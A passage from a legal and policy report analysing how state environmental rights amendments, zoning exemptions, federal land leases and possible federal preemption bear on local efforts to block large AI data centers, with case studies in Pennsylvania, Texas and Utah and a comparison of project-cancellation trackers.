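The state would reply, fairly, that these justices agreed only that the government holds resources in trust, and that a dispute over royalties has little bearing on who controls zoning. But they also said that local governments are trustees, and it would be odd if the legislature could give a trustee a duty and then forbid it to act. A justice reluctant to go that far could still strike down the law on due process grounds, as Baer would have done with Act 13.

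On balance, a direct copy of West Virginia's law would more likely fail than survive in Pennsylvania, at least for campuses in residential and farming districts. These are the likely results for three kinds of override:

| State law | Likely result under Section 27 |
|---|---|
| Exempts large data centers from all local zoning without reviewing each site | Probably falls |
| Bars stricter rules for data centers than for other industry, but leaves towns to choose the districts | Uncertain, though it has a better chance than the first |
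| Lets a state board override zoning after it reviews the site's environmental effects | Probably stands |

The second row describes the original version of Senate Bill 939. Act 13 contained similar equal-treatment rules, and the court struck them down along with the rest of Section 3304. But Act 13 also required municipalities to allow drilling everywhere. Without that requirement, a township could still keep a data center away from homes, so a court would have less reason to object.

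### Why a town may refuse but need not

Act 13 and Allegheny Township's ordinance both allowed gas wells in every zoning district. The supreme court struck down Act 13, while the Commonwealth Court upheld the ordinance. The two results are consistent if the amendment mainly protects local trustees' judgment of local conditions. Act 13 imposed the same rule on every municipality, which they could not adjust. Allegheny Township made its own choice, set standards for wells and had evidence that drilling suited the area.

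Trustees normally have some discretion, so two careful townships can reach opposite decisions about similar projects. One may refuse a data center because its wells are already running low, while another may accept one on the site of a closed power station, where the land is already industrial. A court will ask only whether each township reasonably considered its environment, even if the judge would have decided differently.

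The burden of proof adds to this difference. A township that refuses a project can use Section 27 to defend its decision if the state tries to overrule it. If the township approves the project, opponents have to prove that the approval unreasonably impairs their rights, which even advocates call "a high bar." *The Pennsylvania Green Amendment & Data Centers* (2026), a guide from Green Amendments For The Generations, advises residents to persuade officials to refuse a harmful project, because defending a refusal is easier than overturning an approval. According to the guide, officials may also refuse if a developer has not provided enough information to judge the environmental effects.

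Following that advice carries some risk, because Section 27 does not rule out an exclusionary zoning claim. A township could more easily defend a refusal if it recorded specific environmental reasons for keeping data centers out of a district.

For people who want less frontier compute, the amendment is useful but limited. Section 27 makes it harder for the legislature to force a data center campus on an unwilling township, but a developer can still look for a willing one. It also restrains only Pennsylvania's government, so a valid federal law overriding local zoning for data centers would prevail over it.

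## Environmental rights in suits against data centers

Section 27 is harder for residents to use once officials have approved a data center or missed the deadline to decide, but plaintiffs in two pending cases are relying on it. One group is challenging a state zoning rule, and the other the air permit for a gas plant that would power a data center campus. Neither case has produced a ruling on the constitutional question yet.

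### What a plaintiff has to show

A plaintiff generally needs a personal stake in the dispute, a government act, harm to something the amendment protects, and a remedy the court can order.

To sue, a plaintiff needs a personal stake in the case, which lawyers call standing. In Pennsylvania, that interest must be substantial, direct and immediate. A neighbor who would hear the generators normally qualifies, but someone across the state does not. *Judge dismisses citizens’ request for data center permit review* (Manchester, 2026) reports that opponents of a large data center near Evanston, Wyoming, failed a similar test in August 2026 because they had not demonstrated how the county's approval adversely affected them. Someone concerned only about the pace of AI development would have the same problem, and would need to support a plaintiff who lives near the site.

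The government act matters because Section 27 binds the state and its localities, not private companies. Green Amendments For The Generations therefore advises residents to raise the amendment every time a data center needs a special approval, change or exception. A data center that is a by-right use and takes its power from the grid gives them few chances to do so. Government inaction is even harder to challenge. In 2015 young Pennsylvanians sued the governor and six state agencies over climate change, and the state supreme court upheld the dismissal in a single sentence, according to Our Children's Trust's *McIntosh v. Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection*.

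Plaintiffs must prove that the harm is an unreasonable impairment under the *Frederick* test. This is easier for a campus with its own gas turbines than for one that draws power from distant plants.

In these suits, a court can cancel a permit, send it back for a better review, add conditions or declare a statute invalid. It is much less likely to order a township to ban data centers. Timing also affects what a plaintiff can get. Green Amendments For The Generations' *Peifer v. Colerain* summarizes a zoning case that a public authority wanted to join. The Commonwealth Court reasoned that if the authority had to wait, it would lose the chance to have the use prohibited and could seek only damages and a clean-up after contamination.

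### Automatic approval in Muncy Township

On April 28, 2026, the developer Danko Holdings applied for a conditional use permit to build three data centers on 100 acres in Muncy Township, in north-central Pennsylvania. The same day, the township's supervisors declared a nine-month moratorium on processing such applications, according to The Express' *Pa.’s Environmental Rights Amendment is the focus* (2026).

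Pennsylvania's planning code gives a municipality 60 days after an application to begin a hearing on a conditional use, and 45 days after the last hearing to decide. If the municipality misses a deadline and the applicant has not agreed to an extension, the law treats the application as approved. Without this rule of deemed approval, officials could block a project by never deciding on it, and the developer would have no refusal to appeal. Muncy's 60 days ran out in late June without a hearing, and in July the developer published notice of the deemed approval.

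The moratorium probably doesn't excuse the delay, since Pennsylvania municipalities lack the power to adopt ordinary zoning moratoria. But the township's solicitor, Joe Orso, believes the developer skipped a step in its haste to file before the moratorium, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Muncy Township solicitor believes data center developer skipped step in process* (2026). If that made the application invalid, the 60 days may never have started.

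On September 25, Green Amendments For The Generations, several residents, the township and its supervisors asked the Commonwealth Court to strike down the deemed approval rule. They argue that approving a project without a hearing violates due process and residents' rights under Section 27. The environmental argument is fairly strong in principle, because a default approval skips the environmental review that Section 27 requires.

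But the township failed to hold the hearing, so the state can blame the township instead of the planning code. The residents are better plaintiffs than the supervisors because they missed no deadline. The state can also argue that neighbors may appeal a deemed approval to the county court. The court normally makes its own findings when the township has made none, so neighbors can still present evidence, though later and at their own expense.

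A ruling against the rule would have large effects beyond data centers, because the rule also covers apartment buildings, shops and other conditional uses. Judges might worry about giving towns an easy way to stall housing. They could limit their ruling to projects that are likely to damage public natural resources, but they would then have to say which projects those are.

Two of the residents, Rae-Ellah and Shawn Tetreault, have also brought the ordinary appeal in county court. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center's 'deemed approval' can move* (2026) reported on December 4 that Judge William Carlucci had let it proceed over the developers' objection. The judge also noted that the developers' separate request to change the township's zoning had expired because the township never acted on it. The developers maintain that the township's silence granted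 their other request.

The Tetreaults could win this appeal on ordinary zoning grounds, which would stop the project without settling anything about Section 27. For example, if the court agreed that the developer had skipped a step, it would not need to decide whether the deemed approval rule is constitutional.

In October, Orso told residents to expect about five years of litigation over the rule, including an automatic appeal to the state supreme court, and no data center in the township for ten years. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Solicitor assures residents data center legal battle could go on for years* (2026) says Orso was trying to ease residents' fears, so the estimate may overstate the delay. Orso also based it on permitting, arguing that under the state's new rules the developer needs a final plan before it can get state permits, and that it does not have one.

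### The Homer City gas plant

Homer City, in western Pennsylvania, once had the state's largest coal-fired power plant, which closed in 2023. A developer is building a gas plant of about 4.4 GW on the same site, and Amazon wants to put 36 data centers next to the plant. The state's environmental department approved the gas plant's air permit on November 18, 2025.

A month later, 15 young people aged two months to 21 years appealed in *McIntosh v. Department of Environmental Protection*. They say the plant would emit about 17.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and that the state approved it although cheaper clean alternatives were available. They want the permit canceled. They rely on Section 27 and the state constitution's protection of life and liberty. University College Cork's *McIntosh v. Department of Environmental Protection* quotes the filing as asserting a "fundamental right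 to a stable climate system".

The case is before the Environmental Hearing Board, a state tribunal that reviews the department's decisions and can consider new evidence. The case challenges a specific government action, so it avoids the difficulty the 2015 climate suit faced in trying to force the state to act.

In March 2026, the Board refused the plant owner's request to merge *McIntosh* with an appeal by three environmental groups. Our Children's Trust's *Environmental Hearing Board Denies Permittee’s Motion to Consolidate Appeals* (2026) reports that Judge Bernard Labuskes found little overlap between the claims. Labuskes understood the central claim in *McIntosh* to be that permitting greenhouse gas emissions on this scale is unconstitutional in itself. This focus gives the young people a clear test case but leaves them few other arguments if the constitutional one fails.

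The plaintiffs in the other appeal have more ways to win because they allege specific errors in the permit, including violations of the federal Clean Air Act, according to PennFuture (2025), one of the three groups. The Pennsylvania Environmental Hearing Board's *Hearing Schedule* lists the hearing in that appeal for December 8 and 9, 2026. *McIntosh* is still in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and is not on the schedule, which runs to August 2027.

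*McIntosh* will be hard to win. Any appeal from the Board goes to the Commonwealth Court, which held in *Marple* that whether Pennsylvania should use natural gas is a question for the legislature. The state can also argue that one plant changes the global climate too little to impair anyone's rights unreasonably. The young people's best answer to *Marple* is that gas only passes through the facility permitted in that case, while the plant the state approved at Homer City will burn it.

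The parties may also dispute how much the plant would emit. *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), a fact sheet by the local opponents Concerned Residents of Western PA, projects 10.5 million tons a year, far below the 17.5 million in the appeal. The higher figure may be what the permit allows and the lower one what the plant is likely to emit. An unrealistic figure could hurt the young people's case, as one hurt the township's in *Marple*. But Labuskes described the claim in terms of the volume the permit authorizes, which suggests the higher figure could matter.

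The same fact sheet cites estimates of 13 to 22 premature deaths a year from air pollution, and says the plant may take up to 34 million gallons of water a day from a nearby creek. These figures come from opponents and would need testing at a hearing. If they are accurate, these harms seem a better basis for a Section 27 claim than climate change, because the amendment mentions "clean air" and "pure water."

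Construction continues because an appeal to the Board does not automatically suspend a permit. By mid-November the builders had set two of seven turbines on their foundations, and the company expects to start generating power in early 2028, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026). The further the work gets, the harder it will be to persuade a court to cancel the permit outright.

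Amazon's data centers need separate approval. The county began its 90-day review of their land development plan in October, so it should finish by January 12, 2027. If the young people win, they will stop only the power plant, and Amazon could look for electricity elsewhere. Finding it might take years, because the campus would need about as much power as several large generating stations produce.

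### Upper Burrell and the missing document

A similarly large project is in dispute in Upper Burrell, a township near Pittsburgh. The developer TECfusions wants to build on a 1,400-acre former Alcoa research site and eventually use 3 GW. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in May 2026, but its supervisors then approved a land development plan for TECfusions (Hollie, 2026, *Upper Burrell residents decry transparency as data center progresses despite moratorium*).

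On August 25, two residents and the environmental group Protect PT appealed that approval in county court. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Protect PT Tries to Undo Approval for SWPA Gas-Fired Data Center* (2026), the appeal objects to the absence of a document, not to the gas turbines or the wells that would feed them. Based on that description, it is an ordinary procedural challenge. It may also mention Section 27, but it shouldn't count as a test of the amendment.

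This may be a sensible choice, because a missing document is much easier to prove than an unreasonable impairment of the environment. If the residents win, though, TECfusions may be able to supply the document and apply again under the rules in force at that time.

The environmental argument could become more important later. A draft Upper Burrell ordinance from August would have required TECfusions to build a power plant for its data center. Protect PT's *Residents Are Furious as Upper Burrell Leaders Silently Publish New Data Centers* objected that the township had no rules for power plants, which pollute more than data centers do. The supervisors unanimously adopted a data center ordinance in October, according to WPXI's *Upper Burrell Township passes new zoning ordinance for data centers* (2026). Making a developer generate its own power protects other customers from higher electricity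 bills, but it moves the pollution next to the data center's neighbors. Those neighbors can then challenge the plant's air permit and measure the local harm.

### New York and Montana

New York's voters added Article I, Section 19 to the state constitution in November 2021. It gives each person "a right to clean air and water, and a healthful environment", but does not specify who must do what to protect it.

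Residents near a large landfill outside Rochester sued the state under Section 19 over the landfill's odors and emissions. In *Fresh Air for the Eastside v. State of New York* (2024), a state appeals court dismissed their claim. It held that Section 19 did not let them force the state to take enforcement action against the landfill's private operator, because such decisions are for officials to make.

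New Yorkers who live beside a noisy data center would probably face the same obstacle if they asked a court to make the state shut it down. Challenging a permit should be easier, because issuing one is an action by the state. For now, New York's pause on state permits for large data centers leaves fewer permit decisions to challenge.

Montana's courts have enforced their state constitution's right to a "clean and healthful environment" much more firmly. They treat it as a fundamental right and apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict it. In *Held v. State* (2024), 16 young people challenged a statute that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. The Montana Supreme Court struck down the statute 6–1. It rejected the argument that Montana's share of global emissions is too small to matter, reasoning that the state must respect the right regardless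 of what other places do.

The plaintiffs in *McIntosh* want Pennsylvania's courts to accept that reasoning. But *Held* only allowed agencies to resume studying emissions. It did not order them to refuse any permit, and Montana's environmental review law generally does not let an agency deny a permit based only on a review's findings. A data center with its own gas plant might therefore face a longer review and still get approval.

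An earlier Montana decision may be more useful to opponents. In *Park County Environmental Council v. Department of Environmental Quality* (2020), the court struck down a law that prevented judges from canceling a permit when the state's environmental review was inadequate. The case concerned mineral exploration, but its holding on remedies applies equally to a data center's air permit. If a judge cancels the permit, the developer has to wait while the state repairs its review.

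Montana's constitutional environmental right also limits its Right to Compute Act, because the constitution overrides a statute if the two conflict. A county that restricted a data center to protect groundwater could cite that right in its defense.

### Hawaii, Illinois and Massachusetts

Hawaii's constitution lets people enforce their environmental right against private parties as well as the government, though state environmental laws define what the right covers. In 2023 the state's supreme court upheld a utility commission's decision to reject a contract for electricity from a wood-burning plant partly because of the plant's greenhouse gas emissions. A data center that needed a similar power contract could face the same objection.

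The Illinois constitution also allows suits against private parties, but the state supreme court held in *City of Elgin v. County of Cook* (1995) that the provision gives people standing without creating a new type of claim, so residents still need another law that the project has broken. Opponents of a data center in Sangamon County asked a court to review the county board's approval of its zoning. A judge dismissed the suit on November 6, 2026 (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*).

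The Massachusetts constitution mentions freedom from "excessive and unnecessary noise," but courts have mostly enforced a different part of the same article, which requires a two-thirds vote of both legislative houses before public conservation land can serve another purpose. That requirement does little for someone who lives beside a data center on private farmland and is bothered by the noise of its cooling units.

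### How much frontier compute these rights cover

The five largest AI data centers, which together have 4.4 GW of IT power, are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. None of these states has a constitutional environmental right that residents can enforce in court. The other 11.3 GW in Epoch AI's database is spread over 94 smaller sites, some of which may be in states with such rights.

The constitution of Virginia, a major data center state, declares a policy of protecting the state's air, land and waters from pollution. But the Virginia Supreme Court held in *Robb v. Shockoe Slip Foundation* (1985) that this provision is not self-executing, which means residents cannot enforce it unless the legislature passes a law that lets them.

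Either of two campuses planned in Pennsylvania could put a substantial amount of frontier compute under one of the country's stronger environmental rights. If Homer City's 4.4 GW went entirely to data centers with a PUE of 1.2, they would have about 3.7 GW of IT power, nearly three times as much as Colossus 2 has now. TECfusions' plan would add as much as 3 GW of demand. Both campuses could end up smaller, since developers often announce more than they build.

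Companies can consider the amendment when choosing future sites, but they have little reason to avoid Pennsylvania yet, because no ruling has shown that it can stop a large data center. If the *McIntosh* suit succeeded, developers might well prefer Ohio or Texas, so the ruling would help people who live near Homer City more than it would reduce frontier compute.

### Bans, delays and better permits

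When residents invoke an environmental right to challenge an approved project, the usual result is a more careful review, as in *Marple*, or a permit with more conditions.

In September 2022, the residents' group Protect PT appealed permits for gas wells in Penn Township, east of Pittsburgh (Pennsylvania Environmental Hearing Board, 2025). In June 2025 the Board cited the state's duties under Section 27 and added conditions to the permits to protect neighbors from noise, light, air pollution and heavy trucks. The township had already negotiated these conditions in a settlement with the gas company, according to PA Environment Daily (2025).

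Similar conditions would make a data center less disruptive to its neighbors, but they would add little to the cost of a campus and hardly change how much computing it can do.

The Board can impose its own conditions because it reviews permits from scratch instead of deferring to the environmental department. State Senator Camera Bartolotta introduced a bill in 2025 to end that kind of review, according to another PA Environment Daily (2025) report. If a future legislature passed such a bill, residents would have less chance of getting a permit improved.

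Ordinary zoning law can give opponents a more complete victory. In 2025 a Pennsylvania court overturned a local board's approval of gas wells and related works in Elizabeth Township. Food & Water Watch's *PA Court Overturns Heracles Decision* (2025) explains that the zoning ordinance did not allow the companies to put several new main structures on residential lots that already had houses, as they had planned. Opponents of a data center would do well to look for a zoning error like this first and use the environmental right as a supporting argument.

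How long a suit delays a project depends mainly on which approvals the developer still needs. In Muncy, the developer lacks state permits and its local approval is in dispute, so starting to build would be risky, and years of litigation could end the project. At Homer City, the developer got its air permit before the lawsuits began and has more than 2,000 people at work, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026). To slow construction there, opponents would need an order suspending the permit, which the Board normally grants only if they show that they are likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

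## Sites that escape local zoning

A county's refusal can stop a data center only if the developer needs the county's approval. The developer of a large campus can avoid a local land use vote by building on unzoned land, working through a state body that is exempt from local rules, or leasing federal land. Congress could also pass a law that overrides zoning on private land.

### Texas counties without zoning power

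Most Texas counties lack the zoning power that Texas cities have. Outside city limits, a county can regulate matters such as floodplain construction and the division of land into lots, but it normally cannot keep a data center off farmland. A nearby city can't easily annex the land to zone it, because since 2019 Texas has generally required the consent of the owners or voters there.

Developers increasingly plan to build on such land. *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas. Nearly half would be in unincorporated areas, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. Developers may be choosing these areas more for cheap land and room for power plants than to avoid zoning, but local officials lose their vote in both cases.

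Two North Texas counties considered data center moratoria. In Hood County, at least eight large projects were pending. The Texas Tribune reported that the debate there had lasted eight hours when the county attorney revealed a letter from state Senator Paul Bettencourt to the attorney general. Bettencourt, who chairs the Senate's local government committee, wrote that counties had no authority to impose moratoria and asked for an investigation of any that did. The commissioners rejected the moratorium. They later voted down a second one and decided to ask the attorney general whether they had the power to impose one, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium*.

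Hill County's commissioners approved a data center moratorium of up to a year in May 2026. The vote was 3–2, and the county attorney had warned that the moratorium might be unlawful (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*). RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued in federal court for $100 million. It argued that the county had exceeded its powers and that the moratorium threatened its ability to qualify for a grid connection. On June 4, about three weeks after the first vote, the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium and adopted a checklist for developers instead (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). RCM Hill later dropped the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 of its legal fees, according to KXXV.

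No court ruled on the county's power to impose the pause. The law firm K&L Gates writes in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) that the repeal appears to confirm that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. That is probably right, since they have only the powers the state gives them. Shane Brassell, the head of the county government, still considers the pause a success because some less desirable projects left and the county learned about others. This is one official's account, but even a legally weak pause could plausibly scare off a developer with other options.

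Texas is probably the largest gap in local control over frontier AI data centers. It already has one of the five largest AI campuses, and a developer that loses a rezoning vote in Indiana can look for a Texas ranch that needs no rezoning. The governor's pause on grid connections is a bigger obstacle to such a move than anything most Texas counties can do.

### Who approved the Stratos project in Utah

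Box Elder County, Utah, had the power to zone but had left large areas unzoned. O'Leary Digital, co-founded by the investor Kevin O'Leary, wants to build Stratos there, a data center campus with its own gas-fired power plant, in a remote valley north of the Great Salt Lake. The project area covers 40,000 acres, more than twice the size of Manhattan, though the Utah governor's office says in its *FAQ on Stratos Project* that most of it will remain undeveloped.

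The main approval came from the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), which Utah's legislature created to develop land connected with the military. Its board voted unanimously for the project plan on April 24, 2026, according to the draft minutes in MIDA's *MIDA Loan Approval Committee Meeting* (2026). The board also adopted development standards that serve as the site's land use code, and an agreement that gives the developer vested rights under those standards.

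The Utah Code's *Creation of military installation development authority* exempts land in a MIDA project area from county ordinances, including those on land use and health. MIDA has "exclusive police power" there, as if it were a city. A project area must include some military land, but it can also include private land many miles away. Private land outside a city can be included only if both the owner and the county consent, and neither can later withdraw consent, according to the statute as published by FindLaw.

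On May 4, the three county commissioners unanimously gave that consent in front of a booing crowd. Their vote put MIDA's plan into effect and moved control of the land from the county to MIDA, but it did not rezone the land or approve any building.

In return, the county got a 55-decibel noise limit, height restrictions and rules to keep the night sky dark, according to Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* (2026). The county also recommends most members of the committee that will review site plans. According to MIDA's minutes, the county would receive at least about $30 million a year in the first phase, rising to about $108 million if the developer builds everything.

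Commissioner Lee Perry argued in KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026) that a "no" vote would not have stopped the project. Because the land was unzoned, he said, the developer could have taken its plans straight to the county's building official, who would have had 21 days to decide and could have rejected them only on safety grounds. But the county could have tried to zone the valley or adopt a moratorium before the developer filed a complete application. In June it did adopt a 180-day moratorium, which exempted Stratos. Perry says the commissioners learned of the deal only around the end of March, so the developer might have filed first. The vote therefore probably mattered more than Perry suggested, though a refusal might not have stopped the project.

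The county attorney rejected opponents' applications for a referendum on the commissioners' two resolutions because the resolutions were "administrative actions", as KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions* reports. The opponents' appeal also depends on the word "irrevocable", as Banta (2026) explains in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*. If the county cannot withdraw its consent, a judge may doubt that voters can. Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (2026) describes a separate suit in which the group and five residents argue that the state constitution never authorized an unelected body to hold such powers.

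Three lawsuits over the project were pending on October 1, but the developer said design work was continuing (KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*). The first phase is limited to 1.5 GW of generating capacity. The total could eventually reach 9 GW, over 40 percent of the combined power that all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database use today. The project still needs state air permits and water rights.

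On December 2, the commissioners banned data centers that need 10 MW or more from the county's unincorporated areas and zoned the remaining unzoned land, mostly for agriculture, closing the gap that had weakened their position. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that Stratos can still go ahead, and that the controversy helped defeat Perry and another commissioner in the June Republican primary. If MIDA asks the county to consent to another project, the county can refuse knowing that a ban applies to the land.

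Utah's legislature chose to require the county's consent, but other states can omit that requirement. New York's Urban Development Corporation, a state agency founded in 1968, can override local zoning on its projects if it finds that complying is not feasible or practicable.

### Federal land and its private tenants

Local zoning does not bind the federal government because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states cannot control the federal government's operations. Unless Congress consents, a county cannot use zoning to stop the Energy Department from building on federal land.

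A private company does not automatically share this immunity when it rents federal land, but the lease may protect it from a local veto. In *Ventura County v. Gulf Oil Corp.* (1979), a federal appeals court held that a California county could not require Gulf to get a zoning permit for drilling that the federal government had authorized in a national forest. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. But in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. It distinguished land use planning, which chooses how land is used, from environmental regulation, which limits environmental damage however the land is used.

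If courts apply the same distinction to data centers, a county probably cannot veto a campus on land that the Energy Department has leased for that purpose. The tenant would still have to follow state environmental rules, including limits on air pollution from gas turbines. But federal laws specifically encouraged the drilling and mining in those two cases. A county could argue that a data center serving private customers has less to do with any federal purpose, especially if the department relied only on a general power to lease spare land. The tenant may also need local permits for power lines or gas pipes that cross neighboring private land.

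The Trump administration is offering federal land partly to overcome local opposition, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four sites for private AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

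Progress has been uneven across Department of Energy sites. In July 2026, the department announced a partnership for a $100 billion campus at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment site (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). The same month, its nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River, where the plan includes 2 GW of on-site power (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*). With a PUE of 1.2, that could supply almost 1,700 MW of IT power, more than any single site has now. At Oak Ridge, however, the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, Pounds reported in August in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

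A year after selecting the sites, the Department of Energy was still negotiating a lease at Savannah River. Building on federal land avoids the need for county approval, but a developer still has to find customers, money and electricity. Even two or three successful projects could matter a great deal, because frontier compute is concentrated in a few very large campuses.

### Whether Washington could override zoning on private land

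The President cannot override local zoning by executive order alone. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can change other people's legal rights only if the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. MultiState explains that President Trump's July 2025 order speeds up federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand but does not override local zoning.

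The December 2025 order gives localities limited protection by exempting data center infrastructure from a planned federal override of state AI laws. The exemption only guides the officials drafting the proposal, so Congress can ignore it. It also does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", which could include changes to local approvals. The order also threatens to withhold federal money, but this threat would be hard to use against a county because a zoning ordinance is not obviously a state AI law, and agencies can attach only the funding conditions that Congress has authorized.

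Congress has much more power. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules for coal mining on private land, although Virginia argued that they interfered with its control of land use. A data center that sells computing nationwide seems at least as closely connected to interstate commerce as a coal mine. Congress would have to state clearly that it was overriding local land use control, because courts are reluctant to assume that it meant to. It also cannot order county boards to issue permits, so it would need to regulate developers directly, for example by giving them a federal license to build.

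Congress has already overridden local zoning for interstate gas pipelines. Under the Natural Gas Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decides whether the public needs a pipeline and approves its route. Local zoning cannot block an approved pipeline, and the company can use eminent domain to take the land it needs if it pays the owners. States keep some power over water pollution, which New York used in 2016 to deny a permit for the Constitution Pipeline. A similar law for data centers would resemble West Virginia's override but apply nationwide.

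Congress took a milder approach to cell towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 leaves zoning decisions to local governments but limits them in several ways:

- They may not effectively prohibit wireless service or unreasonably discriminate among companies that provide it.
- They must decide within a reasonable time.
- They must put a denial in writing and support it with substantial evidence.
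- They may not reject a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if it meets federal limits.

If Congress copied these rules for data centers, a county could still turn down a particular campus, but a countywide ban would be vulnerable to legal challenge. The county might also lose its best reasons for refusing a campus if Congress set federal limits on noise or water use and barred localities from setting stricter ones.

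The usual reasons for these federal laws apply less well to data centers. A single county could block a pipeline or power line that has to cross it, and a phone company needs towers close to its customers, but refusing one data center rarely leaves anyone without service. Supporters of a federal override would have a better case if they could show that local refusals were together causing a national shortage of computing. Congress could also use its commerce power to restrict data centers, as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would do.

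### Two bills to protect local control

Two House Republicans want to strengthen local governments instead. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*, which Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan proposed in August 2026, would forbid federal agencies to override state or local zoning for data centers on non-federal land. It would also bar them from making federal funds for those data centers conditional on a locality giving up its authority. An agency that withheld unrelated money, such as a broadband grant, would not clearly break this rule. The bill also does not cover federal land or stop states from overriding local zoning.

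Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed H.R. 9262, the Local Control Protection Act, on June 11. It addresses the cost of lawsuits, which can push a small township into settling. According to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026), the bill would bar developers from suing a locality in federal court over a denied application if the denial rested on documented findings or on concerns such as water, infrastructure or public health. It would also bar federal agencies from issuing permits for a data center while its developer is challenging a local zoning denial in any court.

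The bill would help a township facing a due process or equal protection claim in federal court. Developers could still sue in state court, where exclusionary zoning and vested rights claims usually go. The ban on federal permits would discourage those state suits only if the project needed a federal permit, for instance to fill wetlands. The bill also might not cover Prologis's suit against Trenton, because Prologis is challenging a limit that voters adopted rather than the denial of an application.

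Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, both will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

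## Whether refusals reduce frontier compute or move it

A town's lawful refusal of a data center applies only within its borders. The developer may drop the project, wait for a friendlier council or build elsewhere, and these choices have very different effects on frontier compute.

### Cancellation, delay and relocation

Cancellation here means nobody ever builds the capacity. Delay means it arrives later than planned. Relocation means the developer or a competitor builds the refused project, or equivalent capacity, somewhere else. Relocation usually brings some delay too, because a new site needs its own land, permits and power.

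Suppose a county rejects a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power, and the developer opens an equal campus in another state six months later than planned. The delay loses 500 megawatt-years of computing capacity (1,000 MW for half a year). If nobody ever replaces the campus, the loss is 1,000 megawatt-years for every year it would have run.

Organizations that track local opposition mostly record what happened to a project at its proposed site. A campus that moves to the next county can therefore appear in their totals as a cancellation, even though the computing capacity still gets built.

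### What the trackers count

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which publishes short summaries and sells the detailed reports. Its first total, reported in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, consists of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, so delays made up nearly three-quarters of it.

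Sources disagree about the period the report covers. The summary refers to "the last two years", and Data Center Watch's website gives 2023 to the first quarter of 2025. *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives May 2024 to March 2025. The longer period is more likely to be right because it comes from Data Center Watch itself.

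Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* gives a total of at least $156 billion in projects for 2025, though it also gives $152 billion. Much of that seems to come from one quarter, since the group's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* counted 20 projects worth $98 billion between late March and June 2025. The $64 billion and $156 billion totals both include early 2025, so adding them would count some projects twice.

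None of these public summaries defines "delayed" or gives the length of the delays, so a project delayed by a month may count the same as one delayed by three years.

Two other trackers count only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found at least $260 billion of canceled investment in the first nine months of the year, about half of it in the third quarter. For that quarter, the tracker Relae estimated $64 billion, a figure unrelated to Data Center Watch's $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 stopped projects, up from seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

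| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2023 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | "Dozens" | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
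| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The figure for the second quarter of 2026 comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), which also reports that the affected projects made up more than half of the large ones Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. Opponents often win, but both shares leave out data centers that drew no opposition, so they overstate the risk to a typical project.

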